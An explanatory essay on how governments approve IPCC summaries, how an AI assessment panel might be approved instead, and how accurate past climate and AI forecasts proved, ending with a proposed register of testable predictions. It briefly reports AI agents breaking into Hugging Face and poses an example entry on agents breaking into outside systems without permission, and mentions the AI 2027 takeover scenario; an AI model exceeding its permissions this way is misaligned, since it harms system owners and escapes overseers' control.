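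The authors answer each objection and may offer new wording. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they gather with the authors at the back of the hall in what the IPCC calls a huddle. A bigger dispute goes to a contact group in another room, led by one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If objections remain, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

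Authors can refuse a change that the chapters don't support. Every main statement in the summary comes with references to the chapter sections behind it, so authors can show delegates the evidence, and overruling them would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to resign. According to De Pryck, they did so when governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report, and the delegates then became more cooperative and reached agreement the next day.

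Short of resigning, though, authors have much more power to keep a false sentence out than to keep a true one in.

After governments approve the summary, the authors may make substantive changes to the chapters only to keep them consistent with it, and must list those changes in writing. This seems backwards, because a summary should follow from the chapters, but the list at least lets readers check what changed.

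### Berlin, April 2014

The best-known deletions come from the IPCC's 2014 summary on mitigation, or ways of limiting climate change. The draft included charts of greenhouse gas emissions for four groups of countries, sorted by income. Upper-middle-income countries, which include China, accounted for 75% of the increase in emissions between 2000 and 2010, according to a Princeton University press release republished by Seed Daily.

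Governments were due to agree a new climate treaty in Paris 20 months later. The previous treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, set binding targets only for developed countries. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, think the objectors very likely feared that sorting countries by wealth and past emissions would set a precedent for new targets or payments.

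Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report* quotes an account of the night session by the philosopher John Broome, one of the authors. Other delegations objected strongly to removing the income groups but could not keep them in, because every line of the summary needed consensus. By then it was 4:15 a.m. Delegates went on to reject every proposed compromise, and Saudi Arabia "got its way completely". Other reports say China also pushed for the deletion.

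The dispute also damaged the section on international cooperation. Delegates reached it late, when they were short of time and already irritable, and cut it to about a third of its length. The section on general framing, which they had discussed early in the week, came out longer and clearer. How well a finding fared therefore seems to have depended partly on how tired the delegates were when they reached it.

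Three groups of authors discussed the episode in *Science* that July. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx wrote that the real difficulty was how facts and values mix when scientists advise governments. They had tried to state their assumptions openly, an approach that "came under attack in Berlin", according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*. David Victor and colleagues suggested drawing more attention to the chapters and the Technical Summary, which governments don't negotiate line by line.

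Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed that governments had simply overreached. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation* explains their view that shielding the summary from governments would make it less relevant to policy. They have a point about the charts, because no way of grouping countries is neutral. A chart of growth since 2000 draws attention to China, while a chart of all emissions since 1850 draws attention to the United States and Europe, and both can be accurate. But the natural way to correct a one-sided chart is to print another beside it. Deleting the chart left policymakers with less information and did not correct the imbalance.

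The deleted material stayed in the Technical Summary and the chapters, and one of the charts soon appeared in *Science*. But the Center for American Progress pointed out that the approved summary is the most visible part of the report. An official who read only that summary would not have known what was missing.

The countries on the losing side still approved the document. *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making* (De Pryck, 2021), a study of another negotiation that year, over the Synthesis Report, helps explain why. In its account, participants reach consensus on the document as a whole rather than on each statement, because everyone wants to see some of their own perspective in it. A government may therefore give up a chart it likes to get the other 30 pages approved.

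### What changes between draft and summary

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of all eight summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014. Every summary got longer, by between 17% and 53%, and some passages changed much more than that.

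| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Physical science, 2013: total carbon emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Physical science, 2013: the apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Impacts, 2014: global economic costs | 113 | 259 |
| Mitigation, 2014: international cooperation | 677 | 233 |
| Synthesis, 2014: box on "dangerous" climate change | 156 | 0 |

Authors can win these arguments if they prepare well. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on total carbon emissions in the 2013 summary, and it was reportedly the last part to pass, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of the carbon budget. The authors had learned of the opposition from review comments and rumours, and had worked on the supporting chapter with it in mind. The passage ended up almost twice as long as it had been.

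Omitting the box is harder to defend. It dealt with the article of the UN climate convention that commits countries to avoiding dangerous interference with the climate. Livingston writes that the box was dropped because there was not enough scientific information to support it. But governments had approved a 593-word box on the same article seven months earlier, in the summary on impacts.

Mach and colleagues also sorted all 886 revisions to that impacts summary by purpose. The summary's authors had made 598 of them before the session began, mostly for clarity, rigour and explanation, and the plenary added the other 288. Policy relevance accounted for 15% of the purposes recorded in the plenary, compared with 6% beforehand. Another 6% of the plenary purposes concerned how strongly to qualify a finding, which would include both softening and strengthening.

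These figures, which suggest that approval is fairly harmless, have two weaknesses. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports that Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that produced the impacts summary and called the approval process "a little jewel". More importantly, delegates have to present political objections as questions of clarity or balance, so the stated purpose of a change may not be the real one.

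Word counts can also mislead. The 2014 mitigation summary grew by 27% in words but lost three figures and ten panels that grouped emissions by region or income.

Mach and colleagues measured length, purpose and readability but did not test whether each approved sentence matched the chapters, so their data can't settle whether approval distorts findings. Judging from the known disputes, governments seem seldom to get a false statement into a summary but quite often to keep out a true one about who or what is responsible. In 2023, for example, Finland wanted the Synthesis Report's summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

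### Does approval bind governments?

Defenders of approval usually argue that governments find it hard to reject a text they have agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that because governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". Delegates at climate talks generally expect each other not to reopen approved findings, and campaigners now cite the summaries in court.

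The commitment is weaker than Pachauri implied. After approving the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report at the UN climate conference. Still, the disclaimer suggests that the United States thought its approval meant something. Approval seems to make it more awkward, though not impossible, for a government to reject the science.

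Governments do not approve either AI body's report, so they have made no such commitment to the findings. A minister can therefore ignore both reports without contradicting anything their government has signed.

Copying the IPCC's approval procedure would take a lot of time. Its summaries in 2013 and 2014 averaged about 10,500 words, so a five-day session would cover roughly 2,100 words a day. At that pace, a 4,000-word summary by the UN Panel would take up the entire annual Dialogue on AI governance, which lasts two days at most.

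### A two-thirds vote on an AI report

The Oxford proposal for the UN Panel describes a faster way to approve the text. The full version, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), assigns approval to a council of 40 states, which the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change it. Any state that lost a vote could add a footnote of dissent, much as countries can attach reservations to a treaty. If the council could not reach consensus on the whole report, approving it would take the same two-thirds majority.

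The UN Panel warned in its first report that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Suppose one government with a large AI industry wanted to replace "catastrophic" with "serious". At the IPCC, it could hold out until the other delegations gave in or dropped the sentence. On the Oxford council, it would need 26 allies. If it found only 11, the word would stay and the 12 governments could explain their objection in footnotes. Under this rule, Saudi Arabia would have needed a great deal of support to remove the income groups in 2014.

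Suppose that 27 governments want to add that developing countries will suffer most of the harm. Most studies of AI's effects come from rich countries, so the experts might reply that they don't have the evidence for this claim, though it may turn out to be true. IPCC authors could refuse the addition, but the Oxford experts could not, because Morse and colleagues intend the two-thirds vote to overrule them.

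A majority of that size is quite possible. The G77 has 134 members and would hold about 28 of the council's 40 seats if they were distributed in proportion to UN membership. Its members often disagree with each other, and Morse and colleagues want the leading AI countries on the council too, but the threshold still protects the experts less than it seems to. It also allows 14 governments voting together to withhold approval from an entire report.

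Both problems have fairly simple solutions. The experts could be allowed to reject any amendment that the evidence doesn't support, as long as they give their reasons in public. If a report failed to win approval, the UN could publish the experts' text anyway and list the votes. Morse and colleagues already propose one useful safeguard. Their four working groups would publish separate reports that the council could not edit, so readers could compare those with the approved version.

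In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe a workshop they held with 22 experts on how to estimate the probability and severity of harm from advanced AI. Participants saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body that would bring together risk models built by separate teams, but noted that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. Jackson and colleagues expect similar pressure on an AI body, because the companies developing frontier AI have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their own systems.

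The warning is plausible, though companies would have no vote and would need governments to act for them. The United States and China are the most likely to do so, because most of the leading developers are based there. Delegates at the Berlin session fought over which countries were responsible, which suggests that these governments might not press hardest on the size of the risk. Delegates negotiating an AI report could well keep "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and remove a chart of serious incidents by company or country.

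### Influence without a veto

Governments can influence a text considerably through comments alone. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) studied the comments that governments made on the draft of the IPCC's 2022 mitigation summary before the approval session. Of the 3,646 comments they analysed, IPCC authors acted on 31% in some way, and 8% led to a deletion. The rates might be lower if governments had no veto, since IPCC authors know that a delegation they ignore can raise the same point in plenary.

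Small countries can also send written comments more easily than they can take part in a week of negotiation. Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis and St Lucia all sent large numbers, though the United States sent the most. Crippa and Bayer found that authors favoured comments from their home governments. A government's comments on a passage were about 20 percentage points more likely to succeed if academics working in its country made up a third of the team responsible than if the team had none. An experiment in which 167 IPCC authors judged invented comments with randomly assigned nationalities found no such preference, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

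An AI panel could reduce this risk by having someone from another country decide on each government's comments. It should also publish the comments with its replies, which the AI Safety Report does not do.

Governments could instead approve the questions and leave the answers to the experts. Some participants in discussions organised by Hughes and colleagues thought that approving the outline and reviewing the drafts would be enough to win governments' support. De Pryck noted that authors could then still make the final decisions on the text. But governments can do harm at this stage too. De Pryck's chapter describes oil-producing countries objecting to the term "fossil fuel" in IPCC outlines. It would be safer to let governments add questions to an AI report but not remove any. If each of the UN's five regional groups could add up to five, the experts would have at most 25 extra questions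 to answer.

Approval mainly serves to put governments on record about the findings. Neither arrangement does this, but a published response would. Within three months of each report, a government could state which main findings it accepts, which it disputes and on what evidence, and what it plans to do. The UK government already answers reports from parliamentary committees in much this way, usually within two months. Many governments would send something bland or nothing, and a response would bind them no more than the 2018 approval bound the United States. But the experts' text would stay intact, and governments would have to dispute findings under their own names.

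## What happened when past predictions were checked

A government deciding whether to dispute a finding would want to know how similar findings have turned out. Climate researchers can answer this quite well for their field, because some of their projections are more than 50 years old. The first AI Safety Report dates only from May 2024, so most of the evidence on the accuracy of AI predictions comes from forecasts made outside the official assessments.

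### Seventeen projections of global warming

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature with the temperatures observed after publication. Fourteen came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three from the IPCC's first three reports. The comparison ran to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. The researchers left the IPCC's 2007 report out of the main results because ten years was too short to tell a warming trend from natural variation.

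A climate projection can be wrong because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed the wrong amount of gas. Only the first error is a matter of climate physics. Future emissions depend on economic growth, technology and politics, which a physicist in 1988 had no special ability to predict.

Hausfather and colleagues therefore checked each projection in two ways. They compared projected with observed warming, and they also compared the warming per unit of radiative forcing, the extra energy that human influences trap. For both the model and the real world, they calculated

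implied response = F × ΔT / ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which they put at 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 1°C of warming from 2 watts of added forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.5°C after only 1 watt. The projected warming was double the real warming, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases. The model was right about the climate, and the people who ran it were wrong about emissions.

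On temperature alone, ten of the 17 projections agreed with observations within the margin of error. Four had too much warming and three too little. After the adjustment for forcing, 14 agreed.

The best-known miss is a 1988 projection by James Hansen's team at NASA, which overestimated warming by about 54%. The team had called it perhaps the most plausible of their three scenarios. They assumed forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, gases once common in fridges and spray cans. If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting that assumption leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the margin of error.

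The adjustment can also show that a projection was accurate partly by luck. Hausfather and colleagues give each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 after the adjustment. Several modellers of that period made their models too sensitive by ignoring the time the oceans take to absorb heat, and made the forcing too small by leaving out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The two mistakes roughly cancelled out. The adjustment helped more of the 17 projections pass, but the average score was 0.69 with or without it.

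The adjustment is a little too generous to the scientists. McKitrick (2020), an economist who often criticises climate models, points out that a submodel has to convert emissions into gas concentrations, and concentrations into forcing. A mistake in that conversion is a scientific one, but the adjustment corrects for it along with wrong guesses about emissions from coal and cars. One of the four researchers works at the NASA institute that produced the 1988 projection, but the team has published its data and code, so anyone who suspects favouritism can redo the calculations.

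Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between climate models should adjust for forcing, but a city that built its flood defences for the projected warming needs the unadjusted error, because the whole error affects it, whatever the cause.

### How the measure changes the verdict

In *Have Past IPCC Temperature Projections/Predictions Been Accurate?*, the economist Friedman worked out what temperatures a reader of each of the first four IPCC reports would have expected and compared them with NASA's temperatures up to 2018.

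| IPCC report | Projected warming per decade | Observed warming per decade, to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.3°C (range 0.2–0.5°C) | 0.14°C |
| 1995 | 0.14°C | 0.16°C |
| 2001 | 0.11–0.31°C | 0.17°C |
| 2007 | About 0.2°C | 0.16°C |

Hausfather and colleagues found the 1990 projection consistent with observations even before they adjusted for forcing, although it does badly in this comparison, at more than twice the observed rate. Its skill score was 0.63 on temperature and 0.86 after the adjustment, because the projection had assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did.

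The two checks cover almost the same years, so the difference in their results comes from their methods. Friedman used the average rate that the IPCC gave for the whole of the next century, while Hausfather and colleagues used the projected path up to 2017. Friedman also measured warming from one year to another, while Hausfather and colleagues fitted a trend. Using single years as endpoints is risky because one unusually warm or cool year can change the result. By Friedman's figures, the world warmed by 0.18°C between 2007 and 2018. If 2018 had been 0.1°C warmer, which is within ordinary variation, the rate would have been 0.25°C per decade and the 2007 report's projection would have looked too low instead of too high.

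In 2014, Friedman found that the warming projections in all four reports looked too high, and that actual warming had fallen below the projected range in two of them. By 2021, with more data, only three looked too high, and actual warming was outside the projected range only for the 1990 report.

Friedman still thinks the later reports passed an easy test. Warming from 1910 to 1990 averaged 0.11°C per decade, and extending that trend would have been more accurate than the 1990 report and about as accurate as the other three. This is a reasonable benchmark, but it depends on starting in 1910. In the early 1970s people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have predicted further cooling, whereas modellers at the time correctly projected warming.

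In 2013 the IPCC wrote that the average temperature for 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3–0.7°C above the average for 1986–2005. *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* (2023), a post on the blog Climate Lab Book, shows the years 2016 to 2022 in the middle to warmer half of that range, with 2023 heading for the top. The post concludes that the projection was reasonable but perhaps a little cautious, and that the lower end could have been 0.4°C.

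Some of that caution came from the thermometer records then available, which covered parts of the world poorly and understated past warming. Some of the research that showed this came out too late for the 2013 report. Researchers have since revised the records, which changes the observed temperatures plotted on the chart. Aligning the models with the years 2006–2012 instead of 1986–2005 also changes the projected range.

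The projection is for a 20-year average, so it can't be fully checked until 2036. Even then, one result won't show whether IPCC authors use "likely" accurately, because their scale allows up to a third of "likely" ranges to miss the actual value.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises.

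Both groups were badly surprised by AI. The table gives the probability they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

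Most people in both groups must have expected the Olympiad gold later than 2025, and the superforecasters gave it a chance of about one in 43. The four outcomes were closely related, because a general improvement in language models would raise every score in the table, so it is fairer to treat them as one large surprise than as four. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, compared with one in 500 for the specialists.

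The same superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively.

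Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists did about equally well, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did not beat the simple rules of assuming nothing changes or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules work well for rare events that do not happen and quantities that change slowly, which were the subject of many questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat trend extension.

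The institute also found almost no link between how well people had forecast developments up to 2025 and how worried they were about long-term risks of catastrophe. So an AI panel can't settle a disagreement about loss of control by deferring to the members who best predicted benchmark scores.

### One year ahead

Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is based on a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

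| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
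| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks very accurate, but many respondents had newer information to work from. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which scored 24%, and the organisers updated the starting figures several weeks after the survey opened. A rise from 24% to 40% is much easier to predict than a rise from 2% to 40%.

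Revising a recorded outcome can change how accurate an AI forecast appears. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about six percentage points to 13.

Respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, since the companies had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. However, even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had not expected AI models to give novices meaningful help.

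These forecasters were not typical experts. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Such an enthusiastic group would be expected to overestimate revenue, but they predicted only about half the actual figure.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in that survey, tried vaguer but more practical questions for 2026. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing five tasks by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing five harder ones. Cotra scored these predictions in August, with help from two AI models, in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI systems had already finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad, but no one had shown an AI system organising a wedding. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching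 the milestones 30–50% faster than expected.

One of Cotra's questions, whether AI could write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer-science journal, was hard to score. By August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough for a journal. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics and judged that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit".

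The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded its own forecasts for longer. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Many of the wrong predictions came true later than forecast. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this took until about 2022. The report gives no probabilities for its predictions, so the 48% success rate is hard to interpret. It would be poor for safe predictions but good for bold ones.

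### A scenario marked by its authors

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. Unlike most scenario writers, they included figures that anyone could check.

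They and their colleagues checked the first batch of predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each figure, they estimated how fast the real world was moving as a share of the predicted pace. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction.

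The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first. A plain average of the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging by category seems sensible, but the group chose this method after seeing the results.

The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. Outsiders would be right to use the lower figure, since the graph was what readers saw.

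Over 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later. In April 2026 its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the dates were slightly earlier still (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The largest change came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Early in the year, the group had judged the same measure to be behind schedule. Even in its most aggressive forecast, made less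 than three months before the November update, the chance of such a speed-up was under 4%. All the authors now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

The 4% forecast was specific and looks clearly wrong, but the outcome is itself an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and three times. At 1.3, AI would account for a multiplier of only about 1.2, and the forecast would look much less wrong. Nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether the new dates are better than the ones from August.

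### The AI Safety Report's earlier editions

Nobody seems to have published a check of the AI Safety Report's past statements. Bengio and colleagues list key developments since the previous edition but don't say which of its expectations held up. The table compares five statements about the future with later events. The statements come from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025.

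| Edition | Statement | Events by early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | If trends continue, developers will train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of 2023's largest | Developers rarely publish the figures | Nobody outside can tell |
| May 2024 | AI computing will need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026 | AI would need only about a seventh of what all data centres used in 2025 | Probably right |
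| January 2025 | Letting models reason for longer could bring advances in science, programming and planning | Large gains, including Olympiad gold in 2025 | Right, but with no size or date |
| May 2024 | AI-enabled hacking could emerge as a risk | Attackers use AI tools, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 | Happened, but "could" ruled nothing out |
| January 2025 | Progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Rapid progress | Too vague to judge |

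The statement about computing power is the most precise of the five, but its precision doesn't make it easy to check, because outsiders cannot reliably measure how much computing power developers use. Developers had been increasing the computing power used to train their largest models about fourfold each year. Three years at that rate gives a 64-fold increase, well within the stated range. The January 2025 edition raised the estimate to roughly 100-fold and added an estimate of 10,000-fold by 2030. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

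The electricity figure is easier to assess, but it was also easy to meet. Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The prediction also said "at least", so higher demand could not have made it wrong.

Some statements in the 2024 edition are easy to mistake for forecasts. The edition found no strong evidence that the AI systems of the time could help someone make a biological weapon. By 2025, several companies were adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could give such help. The 2024 finding was not an error, since it described the evidence available at the time, and the edition warned that future threats were hard to rule out. But an official who read "no strong evidence" as reassurance about the next two years would have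 been misled.

The January 2025 edition also contains a useful record of a failed expectation, which assessors seldom provide. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced early results for o3 before the report was published. In a note added at the front, the chair, Bengio, wrote that the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach.

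Five statements picked by hand from two long documents aren't enough to score the AI Safety Report, because a different five could lead to a more or less favorable verdict. The sample does suggest that the report made few statements that events could have contradicted.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

Forecasts of AI capabilities have more often been too low than too high. All four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament exceeded what most participants expected, and four of the five benchmark forecasts for 2025 were at least slightly low. If each of these nine forecasts had been equally likely to be too low or too high, independently of the others, eight or more would have been too low only about 2% of the time.

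These results weren't independent, though. During those years developers taught models to reason step by step, which probably raised most of the scores together. If each survey counts as a single observation, there are only two, and they would agree by chance half the time, as two coin tosses do.

The direction of the error also depends on who made the forecast. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most in 2022, while AI enthusiasts were close in 2025. *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than almost anyone expected, was too high for 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports a similar overestimate. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly good arguments that agents would be completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but agents were still well short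 of that level. In 2026, some of these forecasters who expected fast progress turned out to have been too cautious, though several people had told Cotra in January that the forecasts for the year were probably too bullish.

Extending a trend avoids some of these personal biases, but trends change. Greenblatt estimates that the length of task agents can complete historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 135 days in 2025. That is 6.5-fold growth over a year instead of 3.3-fold, so someone who extended the long-run trend into 2025 would have predicted about half the growth.

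It would be unwise for AI assessors to scale up every new forecast because past ones were too low. By Friedman's figures, for example, the world warmed at slightly less than half the rate the IPCC projected in 1990. If the IPCC had known this and halved its next projection, it would have told governments in 1995 to expect 0.07°C of warming per decade. The actual rate was 0.16°C.

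## How a required check on predictions would work

The IPCC's 1990 projection was too high partly because its authors assumed that the forcing from greenhouse gases would grow faster than it did. Authors can learn from such a mistake only if they have a record of what they predicted and assumed. Neither AI body publishes such a record. A required check would oblige both bodies to write testable predictions, have outsiders test them, and publish the results in the next report. In the UK, the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* places a similar duty on the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the government's official economic forecasts and must assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year.

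In the IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025), the chair suggested making more use of "ex-post evaluation", which means studying whether a policy worked after a government introduced it. Despite the similar name, this would include studying whether a carbon tax cut emissions but not whether IPCC authors had predicted those emissions correctly. IPCC authors have sometimes voluntarily checked their predecessors' projections, for example in the opening chapters of the 2013 and 2021 physical-science reports. According to Beck and Siebenhüner, the IPCC's reviews of itself at the start of a cycle cover its management, scope and working groups. The IPCC is due to review its procedures, and governments could use that review to add a duty to check projections.

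### From a sentence to an entry

The United Nations said in announcing the UN Panel's preliminary report that the Panel "warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". A government will probably read that as a statement about the next few years. But the warning includes no measure, date or probability, so nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether it was right.

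On the day it publishes a report, the Panel could also publish a register, a table of every statement the report makes about the future. These entries show what the register might contain, using invented probabilities.

| Statement | Measure | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will soon manage software jobs that take weeks | METR estimates that the best public model completes 160-hour tasks half the time | By 30 June 2028 | 60% |
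| Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI discloses that its agent broke into an outside system without permission | 1 May 2027 to 30 April 2028 | 70% |

The entry on safeguards covers only part of the original warning, and it depends on companies admitting to break-ins. The Panel would need several such entries to cover the warning adequately, but writing them would make the members decide what they expected to happen.

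The first step is to find the predictions in a report. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 3,881 judgements in reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. About 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely") and the rest explained past or current events. The analysts sorted their own judgements, and their managers had the final say. For the UN Panel, an outside reviewer should do the sorting, because authors could otherwise leave out the predictions they were least sure of.

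The measure needs to be precise enough that a judge does not have to interpret the prediction years later. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. One of the essay's claims was true if it meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. The post graded a broader reading because the essay's policy advice depended on it. That was reasonable, but another grader could have chosen the narrower reading and given Aschenbrenner a better mark.

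Each entry should also name the data that will be used to check the prediction. Statisticians keep revising economic statistics, so the OBR used those released on 12 February for its 2026 evaluation. An entry about an AI test would also need to give the set-up, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and 70.3% with another.

Dates matter just as much. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014), a paper on US intelligence, compares the prediction that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would likely lose power "soon" with the prediction that he would likely lose it by 31 December 2015. Assad fell in December 2024, so the dated prediction was wrong, but someone could still defend the other one.

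To get a probability, each member could privately write down an estimate, and the Panel could publish the median and the spread. Two judges from outside the Panel would later decide what had happened. In the Canadian study, two outside experts coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them, so the Panel would also need a third judge to settle disagreements. The work would be light, at 80 hours a year for the first two judges combined if each spent an hour on each of 40 entries.

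### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose a panel makes three predictions:

| Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
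|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| | Average | 0.18 |

Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, so the panel did somewhat better. Nearly all of its score comes from the event it thought 70% likely.

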